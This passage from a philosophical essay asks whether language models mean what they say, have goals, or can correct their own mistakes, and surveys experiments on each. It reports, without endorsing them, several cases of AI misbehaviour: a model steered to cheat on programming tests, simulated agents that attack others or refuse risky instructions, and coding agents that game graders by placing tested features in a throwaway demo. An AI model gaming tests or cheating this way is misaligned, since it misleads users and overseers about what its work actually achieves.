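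Still, the desire behind a booking usually belongs to the customer. One of Lake and Murphy's examples is "Book a flight from New York to Miami", and the system that books it doesn't want to go to Miami. They also group desires, goals and plans together, although evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme in advance, but few people would conclude from this that it wanted anything.

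### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' sentences mean nothing because models lack suitable intentions. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners could easily interpret her words as true. If so, her intention helps to fix what "bat" means here.

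On this account, the intention can be implicit, so Sita doesn't have to be able to put it into words, and neither does a child. Roughly, she implicitly intends to say that the animal is stuck if her thought about the animal leads her to speak. She must also have implicit beliefs about what her words mean and how others will take them. These conditions are much weaker than Grice's, and they don't depend on Sita's own needs.

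According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models fall short even of this because of how they process text. The software that splits text into tokens gives "bat" the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think nothing inside a model indicates that its numbers stand for language, since networks of the same design can process brain scans or proteins. They add that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about which tokens go together. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the right subway line, but they say a model has no memories of either place to consult.

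This account leaves out most of what happens inside a model. "Bat" starts with the same number wherever it appears, but later layers use the surrounding words to tell its senses apart, as the clusters inside BERT showed. The features for Texas that led Claude 3.5 Haiku from Dallas to "Austin" look rather like Sita's memory of the subway line. If an implicit intention requires only that a thought about something explains the words, this evidence counts in the model's favour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to deny that the state for Texas is about Texas, which is a dispute about mental content.

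The argument from training also doesn't justify its conclusion. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people can have intentions about other things, such as bats. Later training also includes more than prediction, since preference training and task training score whole answers that the model has written. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea raises a more general objection, which is a good reply to the point about token numbers. No neuron has intentions either, so if a system had no intentions whenever its parts had none, people would have none.

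Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the surprising conclusion that there is no fact about whether "bat" in this answer means the animal. They hold that the reader pretends a competent speaker wrote the sentence and chooses the interpretation most likely to teach her something. They call the result "ersatz meaning". It is easier to believe that the word does mean the animal, and that something other than a Gricean intention gives it that meaning.

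### Bodies, stakes and feelings

Other critics think models lack something more basic than intentions. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) take an enactive view, on which language is something living beings do together, not a body of text that a machine could capture. They think models lack a body, real participation in a shared activity, and precarity, all of which human speakers have. A living body is precarious because it is always wearing down and has to act to stay alive, and its actions create new needs, as when walking to find food makes an animal hungrier. Conversation is precarious too, because someone who smooths over one misunderstanding may cause another, and she can lose face, friends or a job, whereas a model has "nothing at stake".

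This is close to the argument from needs, but it includes social risks as well as bodily ones, so it fits the toddlers who wanted a partner to share their interest in a puppet.

Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak". On platforms that automatically filter certain words, people write "unalive" for "dead" or "leg booty" for "LGBT+" because they care about these subjects and are determined to keep discussing them. Birhane and McGann grant that a model could swap words if prompted to, but they doubt that it would do so just to keep a conversation going. They argue that if models felt such pressures, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

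Models have since done something like steering a conversation. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, talking to each other with no particular task, nearly always turned to the subject of consciousness, and many of the conversations went on to gratitude and spiritual themes. This is weak evidence that the model wanted to discuss those things. Each copy was replying to another with the same habits, so a slight leaning could have grown over many turns without either copy aiming for those subjects. But a critic can no longer rely on the claim that models always follow the user's lead.

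Having something at stake is also not enough to mean anything. A bacterium may die at any moment, but it means nothing by what it does. And some remarks put nothing at risk, as when a man alone in his kitchen reads a crossword clue aloud. Birhane and McGann could answer that his words still belong to a life in which much is at stake. But that makes precarity a condition on the speaker's life as a whole, so we learn little from it about what he is doing with this particular remark.

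Bennett argues that to intend something is to have a goal, that goals depend on preferences, and that preferences come from feelings, which natural selection gave us. In Bennett's mathematical model, an organism attaches feelings and a degree of preference to each of its symbols. Two organisms' symbols are roughly equivalent, written α ≈ ω, if the associated feelings, experiences and preferences are similar enough. Bennett then rewrites Grice's first condition so that a speaker who means α intends her listener to interpret the situation with some symbol ω ≈ α. Since a language model has no feelings, it has no symbols equivalent to ours, and Bennett concludes that today's models "do not mean anything at all".

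Bennett's equivalence condition seems to explain when two speakers can understand each other, not when one of them means something. Bennett partly acknowledges this by describing a machine with feelings unlike ours, which would mean what it said although we might never work out what that was. So a lack of *human* feelings could at most make a model hard to understand. To show that it means nothing, Bennett needs the stronger claim that it has no motives of any kind. Bennett suggests that whatever drives a model comes from our prompts, but also allows that reward functions could simulate feelings. This second point could count against Bennett's conclusion, since developers now train models extensively on rewards. But a reward in training is not a feeling that the model has while it writes, so training on rewards would not by itself give the model motives.

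### Words that mean more than their speaker intended

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' sentences are meaningful; sentences are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions; and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the sentences are meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who call ChatGPT a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", reject the claim that chatbots have no such intentions. Stone and Stojnić accept both of these claims and deny that meaningful sentences require intentions.

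Their best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false about rats, and would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that a speaker's idea activates several related words at once, and that the speaker sometimes says the wrong one.

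For Stone and Stojnić, the word a speaker has used depends on which entry in her mental dictionary produced the sound. This also explains Sita's bat without appealing to her intention. The entry for the animal produced her word, so she said something false about an animal. In the slip about rats, the entry doesn't match the speaker's intention, and we judge what was said by the entry.

They give a similar example about a whole message. A doctor wants to remind his child about a school test but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. It would be odd to tell her that the message had only seemed to mean something.

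Several other philosophers reject the requirement, including Attah (2025) and Pepp (2025). Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, points out that communicative intent is often absent or unreliable even among people. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, argues that a whole community could have a flourishing language even if none of its members had communicative intentions. He still thinks that we cannot explain linguistic meaning without some psychological notions.

 

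These arguments concern linguistic meaning, though, and a quiz contestant can say "rats" without meaning rats. Stone and Stojnić explicitly set aside whether Claude itself means anything, and they doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. One of their reasons is that training rewards wordings rather than messages, so it might favour answers that begin with "Yes" whatever comes next. Another is that an intention involves commitment. Someone who has decided to make pancakes stops considering waffles, even if waffles would have been better. They see no such commitment in a system that picks whatever is likely to earn the most reward.

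But rewards shape a model during training, and the trained model doesn't ordinarily use them as it writes. What it does while writing is an empirical question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, planned a rhyme in advance, which was a modest kind of commitment.

### A name nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald offer an argument that models have intentions. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

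They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names the things in it. If it calls a small frog "Ted", both the frog and that use of the name are new.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people's intentions could explain such names instead. These intentions could come from the judges in preference training, but models without that training also seem able to do the task. They could come from the designers, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* would suggest, but that explanation again depends too much on why the designers built the model. They could come from the user, but a program could have generated the prompt at random. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader's intentions are the most promising option, though a reader can also find meaning in marks the wind has made in sand. It is simpler to say that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight"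 to stand for Robespierre.

Stone and Stojnić reply that a human player's intentions wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose a friend gives the same description but has misremembered her history and is thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary. They say her text is still about Robespierre. This example is less convincing than the slip about rats, because what a player has in mind seems to matter in a guessing game. If we guessed "Robespierre", she could fairly say that the answer was Barras, and we could complain that her clues were wrong.

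It is less clear that a model has anyone in mind. Murray Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions may not have chosen an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The clues about Marion Starlight fit hardly anyone but Robespierre, so they can't show whether GPT-4 chose him first. A vaguer description would be a better test. If the model named the same person every time someone reran the end of the game, that would be evidence that it had settled on somebody.

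### Ascribing wants because they predict

Lederman and Mahowald's argument relies on interpretationism, a view they trace to Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and others. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. When a woman buys a cup of coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be extremely complicated. Saying that she wants coffee is simple, and it also predicts what she will do if the café is closed.

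Interpretationism makes needs irrelevant. The woman's desire for coffee explains her behaviour whether or not coffee does her any good, and a model could have desires in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some chance of being true should take the invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. They don't claim to have proved the view.

Many people will feel that behavior is too weak a basis for ascribing wants to a machine. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, although he thought this was more useful for machines whose workings we don't understand. A critic like Bennett might say that a person who wants coffee also *feels* something. But we ascribe wants to other people on the basis of what they do, and someone who buys coffee every morning without any noticeable craving still wants it.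 The view is weaker when a system's apparent wants change with its instructions. If a user tells a chatbot to play a pirate, supposing that it wants gold will predict its next remark very well, but it seems better to ascribe that want to the character than to the chatbot.

### Speaking with nothing to gain

If speaker meaning required needs, people whose words do nothing for them would mean nothing. When a hospital patient says in Polish that his chest hurts, an interpreter may tell the doctor, "My chest hurts." She intends the doctor to learn what the patient said, though she isn't claiming to be in pain herself. They are all talking because of the patient's need. The hospital may pay her, but a volunteer would mean the same thing by those words.

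An interpreter can even pass on a message she doesn't fully understand. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and later reports it without knowing which sort of bat was meant. They think the first speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported, though Sita still intends to report what she heard. They regard such cases as rare but allow that part of what a speaker means can come from someone else.

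A company spokesperson says "We regret the delay", although she personally regrets nothing. Her aim in saying this came from her employer, and her salary explains why she adopted it, but not what she means. Her statement would have meant the same even if the company had gone bankrupt before payday.

Someone can mean what she says without benefiting from it, even indirectly. Suppose a hiker has fallen through a rotten footbridge and knows she will die before anyone comes. She scratches "bridge unsafe" on a rock by the path. She clearly means the warning, though it can't meet any need of hers and she won't live to find out whether it works. Premise 1 is therefore false if it concerns present needs. It may still be true of wants, since the hiker wants other people not to fall.

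A defender can point out that the hiker learned to speak and came to care about other people during a whole life of needs. Every human speaker has such a past, so we can't learn from human examples whether it is necessary. Every pianist has felt hunger too, but hunger isn't part of what it takes to play the piano. The hiker's past explains how she became able to warn people, but her message is a warning because she now intends someone to read it and stay off the bridge.

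Birhane and McGann hold that even our most flexible goals are ultimately grounded in the needs of a living body, which is a reason to think meaning and needs are more closely connected. If a being with no needs could never develop aims, then meaning anything would require a life of needs, even if particular remarks served no need. Systems that have never had such a life are the natural place to look for counterexamples.

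### Goals and preferences in current models

In spring 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. They told it to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It looked for suppliers, set prices and wrote to customers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. This time, a model used words about milk to pursue a goal.

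The goal was not very firm, since employees talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A shopkeeper with rent to pay would probably have given fewer discounts. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and it is hard to describe what they do without mentioning goals. An agent trying to fix a program will run a test, drop an approach that fails and try another. But the goal normally comes from a user's instruction, and the agent stops when the task is done.

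Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something more like a motive in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to emotion concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tests it could not pass honestly, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely to cheat. The patterns also influenced which of two activities the model preferred.

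These states partly fill the role that Bennett assigns to feelings, because they affect preferences and behaviour. But they mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage, and they also became active for other people and characters in the text, so they are a poor match for a lasting mood. The experiments count against the claim that nothing inside a model plays the role of a motive, but they don't show that the model feels anything, and the researchers don't say that it does.

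Other researchers have given models something to lose, at least in a simulation. In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami let language models control agents in a simple world where acting uses energy and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Many agents gathered and shared energy when it was plentiful, and some attacked others when it was very scarce. The agents' compliance with instructions to fetch treasure fell from 100% to 33% when the treasure lay beyond a lethal poison zone.

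These simulated agents need energy to stay in the simulation, but the model that chooses their moves doesn't. If an agent dies, the program stops prompting the model for that agent's moves, and the model continues to respond to other users. The model could also have produced the same moves by continuing a familiar kind of story, since its training text includes many characters who try to stay alive.

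The closest thing to a toddler's "no" may be a feature Anthropic introduced in August 2025, which lets some Claude models end a conversation if a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks and to end such conversations when it could. A model that does this is acting against what the user wants, so it can't simply be adopting the user's goal. Anthropic did train the model to refuse harmful requests, but parents also train children to dislike cruelty, and we still consider the dislike the children's own.

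Even so, ending a conversation meets no obvious need of Claude's. A toddler who refuses more peas goes on with her dinner, but when Claude ends a conversation, it usually has nothing else to go on with, and its next conversation starts without any memory of the last. If Claude does prefer to end a conversation, doing so doesn't keep the model running or spare it from anything later.

### Whose goal it is

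A system has a goal if it works towards a result and changes what it does when something gets in the way. Unlike an unmet need, an unmet goal doesn't have to threaten the system itself. A chess program has the goal of winning but can lose every game without being harmed. The agent in the shop had the goal of making a profit, but its "bankruptcy" would have ended the experiment without destroying the model. If these descriptions are right, a system can have goals that serve no need of its own.

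This weakens Birhane and McGann's claim that goals must be grounded in bodily needs, although they could reply that the goals belong to the people who built and instructed the system. The spokesperson's aim also came from her employer, but it is hers too, partly because she has other aims and can weigh it against them. She might refuse to lie, or resign to look after a sick parent. The model in the shop apparently had little to weigh against profit except a wish to please its customers, if "wish" is the right word.

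Suppose an agent like this orders chocolate milk and the supplier sends plain. It writes back, "We ordered chocolate milk", and keeps writing until the right bottles arrive. If a human buyer did this, we would assume that she meant what she wrote and was trying to get the supplier to understand the order and correct it, whether or not she drank milk herself. The agent's persistence is some evidence that it is trying to do the same, but not proof, because a much simpler program could resend a complaint until a delivery matched an order. Better evidence would be that the agent changed its message to suit the supplier's particular mistake, as the older toddlers did when an adult misunderstood them.

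## What self-correction requires

An agent that orders chocolate milk and receives plain can discover the mistake by comparing the delivery with the order. A critic may reply that a toddler discovers mistakes differently. When she says "milk" and gets water, or her father misunderstands her, something has failed for her, so she notices and tries again. According to the critic, nothing fails for a language model in this way, because it has no use for the things it asks for or describes. The critic concludes that a model can't correct itself and can only produce text that looks like a correction.

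Researchers can test the claim that correcting mistakes requires a need, unlike most claims about meaning. If it is true, models without needs should be bad at correcting mistakes, and whatever makes them better at it should work by giving them a need, or something like one.

### The steps of a correction

To correct a mistake, a speaker needs a standard for her words and evidence that they fall short of it. She then has to find what is wrong and change it. To do better next time, she also has to remember the correction.

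A need can help with several of these steps, but something else can usually do the same job.

| Step | What a need can contribute | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Having a standard | It settles what counts as success | A question, an instruction or a test |
| Getting evidence of failure | It stays unmet | An error message, a reply or a contradiction |
| Locating the fault | Very little | A detailed error message, or a check of each part |
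| Revising | A reason to try again | An instruction or a trained habit |
| Keeping the lesson | A reason to remember | Stored notes or changed weights |

A toddler who asks for milk and gets none can tell little from her thirst about what went wrong. She may have used the wrong word or mumbled the right one, or there may be no milk in the house. She learns much more if her father replies, "Juice?" In the experiment where an adult misunderstood children but accidentally gave them what they wanted, the older toddlers still corrected the adult, because the adult's reply showed that they had been misunderstood.

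Many of a child's mistakes don't affect her needs. If she writes that 7 × 8 is 54, she won't go hungry. She finds out she was wrong when her teacher marks the page, or when she adds up seven eights and gets 56.

### How an error can reach a system

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives an account of correction that doesn't rely on needs. Reynolds accepts that a model's words may refer and that its states may have content, but argues that neither enables the model to catch a new mistake. Izzy, whose only connection to the world is a screen, may refer to Peano as successfully as anybody else. But if he is wrong about something and no message ever reveals it, he has no way to find out. Theories of misrepresentation leave the same gap, since they explain what makes a frog wrong about a pellet but not how the frog could discover its mistake.

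Reynolds distinguishes inherited correction from live correction. The people who wrote a model's training text had often corrected themselves and one another, for example by changing recipes that didn't work, and the model inherits the results. In live correction, a mistake the system makes now can change what it produces now. Suppose a laboratory instrument shows that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the sample had contained more, the reading would have been higher. A model that prints "3.2 mg" because laboratory reports often contain such figures may be right by chance, but it would have printed the same thing whatever was in the sample.

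Inherited correction is also only as good as the aims of the people who did the correcting. Propagandists, for example, revise their texts to persuade readers, so a model that learns from those texts inherits corrections that were not aimed at the truth.

For live correction, Reynolds requires that information about the subject reach the system and that the system be able to register a mismatch. The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response, and the response must be able to improve the output in time. The check must also be reasonably independent, so that it doesn't repeat the error it is supposed to catch. The "system" may include search tools, sensors and human reviewers as well as the model. If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted but everybody ignores the alert, the system as a whole can't correct the thermometer.

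None of these conditions includes a need. Some philosophers say that chatbots produce falsehoods because they are indifferent to the truth, which is close to Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. Reynolds thinks the problem is that the relevant facts can't reach the chatbot, which lacks "a route, not a better attitude". This seems right about the lead, since someone who cares deeply about the sample still has to measure it, though caring might be why she does.

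If Reynolds is right, each new source of evidence should help a model with some tasks and not others. Access to medical guidelines should help it report what doctors recommend, but not what a particular patient's blood pressure is today. Access to a measuring device should help it report the blood pressure, but not the recommendations. If guidelines alone improved both kinds of answer equally, that would be evidence against Reynolds's account. Reynolds doesn't report any experiments that test these predictions, and acknowledges that a simpler theory that considered only what information a system has would also predict this pattern.

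### When a second look helps

To test self-correction, researchers often have a model answer a question, review its answer and then give a final one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *b* the chance that the review spoils a right answer, and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, with b = 0.05 and f = 0.1. When it reviews them, it spoils 4 of the 80 right answers and fixes 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.78, even though the model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the model can run a test, so that b = 0.01 and f = 0.5, accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.892.

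If a is the model's accuracy before review, f is the share of its wrong answers that review corrects, and b is the share of its right answers that review makes wrong, then review helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy, f has to be more than four times b, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. So a more accurate model has to be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for review to help.

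Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula and measured these chances on school maths problems. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% and spoiled only 3.2%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to fix.

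Telling a model to be more critical doesn't solve this problem. When Yang and colleagues told the small Llama model to look for errors, it fixed 48.7% of its wrong answers, up from 29.3%, averaged over three sets of questions. But it also changed 32.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, up from 9.1%. Encouraging it to be confident lowered both rates. So even if a need made a model more critical of its own answers, that alone might do as much harm as good.

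In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one unaided review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This makes b zero, because nobody asks the model to reconsider a correct answer. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers this way, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

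Huang and colleagues also showed that extra attempts can help without any self-correction. When they had a version of GPT-3.5 answer each maths problem three times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%. An experiment that compares a reviewed answer only with a single first attempt may therefore overstate how much the review helped.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves in general tasks. The main difficulty was producing good feedback. Prompting alone did work in some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where a model could split its answer into parts and check each one. Models also corrected themselves well when they had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

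Better evidence and more training helped the models correct themselves, though neither gave them a need. That counts against taking these failures as confirmation that a system with nothing at stake can't correct itself.

### Training a model to check

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its answers to maths problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make its first answer as good as possible and then leave it alone. This earned plenty of reward but taught it nothing about correcting mistakes. The researchers therefore added a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

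bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, r₂ is the same for the second answer, and α is a positive number the researchers chose. The model received the bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse.

| | First answer right | Final answer right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
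| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

The model became somewhat better at fixing wrong answers and much better at leaving right ones alone. During training, a program compared its answers with the correct ones, but the model had no such help when Kumar and colleagues tested it. In Reynolds's terms, the program provided live correction during training, and the model kept only the effects. Those effects can be enough for a maths problem, which contains everything the model needs to check its work, but not for questions about events since training.

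Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, often including remarks like "Wait, let me check that." Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this rechecking achieves in eight such models. They found each point where a model reached a possible answer to a maths problem, then looked at whether its later reasoning changed that answer. More than 90% of the rechecking left the answer as it was, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rechecking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

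These figures probably understate how much the models corrected themselves. If a model makes a mistake and catches it before reaching any answer, Kang and colleagues count that as ordinary working. They also found that training smaller models on text with more rechecking raised accuracy by about four points, nearly all of it through better first answers. They suggest that such text shows a model several ways to reach the same answer.

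*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a contradiction or a failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model revisits a step when no error has come to light. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. The reasoning models had no more at stake than the ordinary ones, which is evidence against the view that only a system with something at stake would look for mistakes unprompted. However, the researchers counted only corrections that led to a right answer, so the result doesn't show how often revisiting a step made things worse.

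### When the question supplies the standard

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested unaided review on newer models and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. In one task, a model has to find values that satisfy all of a long list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding the values is hard, but checking them is easy because the model can go through the conditions one at a time.

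On this task, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected 73% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning test, the same model corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Within the reasoning test, models generally improved more on question types that other models rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

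Stav and colleagues didn't compare the reviews with extra attempts followed by a vote. But a fresh attempt at the list of conditions would probably have made some of Haiku's right answers wrong, so the model seems to have been checking them. Nobody told it which answers were wrong. It got its evidence by comparing its answer with the question, which supplied the standard. For a task like this, a model doesn't require a need of its own or a signal from outside to correct itself.

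Without a clear standard, a model that reviews its answer may just replace it. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had a chance to reconsider its clue, it changed it on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Reconsidering also can't make up for missing evidence. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tested whether models could predict danger from the early part of a video. Their accuracy was 15 to 26 points lower when they corrected themselves while reasoning. Models may reconsider harder cases more often, which could explain part of the difference. But *RiskCueBench* attributes it to insufficient visual evidence, which is plausible. If the video stops before a driver brakes or fails to brake, the model can't find out which happened by thinking longer. The result fits Reynolds's prediction,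 although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

### The same mistake in someone else's words

The clearest evidence against the critic's explanation comes from models that miss a mistake in their own text and catch it in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. For example, after the question "What is 1 + 1?", the statement "The answer is 3" appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then compared how often the model still arrived at the right answer:

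blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%. Across 14 non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

A model has no more at stake in a user's calculation than in its own. If it missed its own mistakes because it had nothing at stake, it should miss the user's as well.

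Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of fine-tuning examples, the typical example contains no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 of them in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. The word "Wait" seems to prompt the model to use an ability it already has, and it doesn't give the model anything to lose.

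However, Tsui had written these errors into the models' replies. When models had made and missed an error themselves, they caught it only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time after seeing it in a user's message. Models probably miss many of their real errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them, and neither the word "Wait" nor a need of their own would fix that.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on wrong steps in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. The researchers asked nine models to check their work, sometimes repeating the wrong claim as though it came from a user, a software tool or a stored memory. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was repeated with the most effective of these sources. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 never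 rejected wrong claims that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% of them when they also appeared as a stored memory.

Each combination had only 30 problems, and part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. The labels didn't make final answers more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. But the models did point out the error more often, which matters to anyone who relies on their working.

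A model can also notice that something is wrong and misjudge who did it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the word "the" in models' answers while the models were writing them. When "doormat" appeared in an answer about the alphabet, one model suggested that the user had made a typo. When "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, another model apologised for a mistake it hadn't made. Correcting *oneself*, unlike fixing a text, arguably requires knowing who wrote the words, and these models had little evidence of that. A person whose notes somebody had secretly edited might make the same mistake.

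### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents that write software can get outside evidence by running it, but they don't always do so. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how often agents ran a demonstration of a program they had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%, and Gemini Flash in none. Somebody who needed the program would surely have tried it, but Sonnet needed it no more than Gemini Flash did. Something else, presumably training, must explain why Sonnet always checked.

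Running a test helps only if the test is good. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had agents fix bugs in real software projects. One agent wrote a test based on the bug report, and another revised its repair until the repair passed the test or the agent ran out of attempts. Hidden official tests then checked whether the bug was really fixed. The table gives the share of bugs fixed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and by a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

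| Tests available during the repair | GPT-5.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 61.2% |
| Tests by the same model | 85.7% | 57.3% |
| Tests by GPT-5.6 | 85.7% (the same tests) | 65.3% |
| Official tests | 89.7% | 69.4% |

Qwen did worse at fixing bugs with its own tests than with none. A good test fails on the faulty program and passes on a correct repair, but only 22.2% of Qwen's tests did both. The rest were either unusable or incorrect, and Qwen risked revising its work to pass the incorrect ones. After researchers trained one copy of Qwen to write tests and another to repair programs, the pair fixed 72.6% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% for the trained repairer without tests.

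Tao and colleagues explain why an agent that tests its own work can be falsely reassured. Suppose a program fails only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this may repair and test only the ordinary case, then conclude the bug is gone. The researchers therefore had one agent write the test without seeing the repair, and didn't let the repairing agent change the test. This gives some of the independence that Reynolds requires, but two copies of a model can still misread a bug report in the same way.

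*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that a test can help a coding agent find a fault, but that a test with the wrong expected result can misdirect the repair. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly warns that running a program can create false confidence if the standard for judging the result is poor.

### Whose standard it is

A critic can accept these results and still object that the models were correcting their work to someone else's standard. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the rhetorical habit of correcting oneself mid-sentence, argues that self-correction in text can work "even without a mind behind it" if it is tied to something concrete, such as a tool's result. The critic may reply that such self-correction only imitates what the child does.

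But people often correct themselves by standards that aren't their own. A proofreader may have no interest in the drainpipes a leaflet describes and may think the publisher's comma rule is silly, but she still corrects her own mistake when she goes back and adds a comma she missed. If the critic insists that "true" self-correction requires a standard based on the corrector's own needs, the conclusion that models can't truly correct themselves follows from the definition and can't be used to predict which mistakes they can find and fix.

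The objection is more convincing when the standard is wrong. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build a software library, a collection of code for other programs to use. When the agents could run the tests used to grade their work, they passed by putting the tested features in a throwaway demonstration, while the library itself was unused or missing. By the standard of the tests, the work needed no correction. A user who needed the library would notice the problem as soon as she tried to use it.

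A person can still feel a need after a substitute standard has been met. If a father praises his daughter for pronouncing "milk" clearly but doesn't pour any, she will ask again. Having needs therefore helps with self-correction, but only to a degree, because many false beliefs never cause any trouble for the people who hold them. For example, someone could go through life wrongly believing that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

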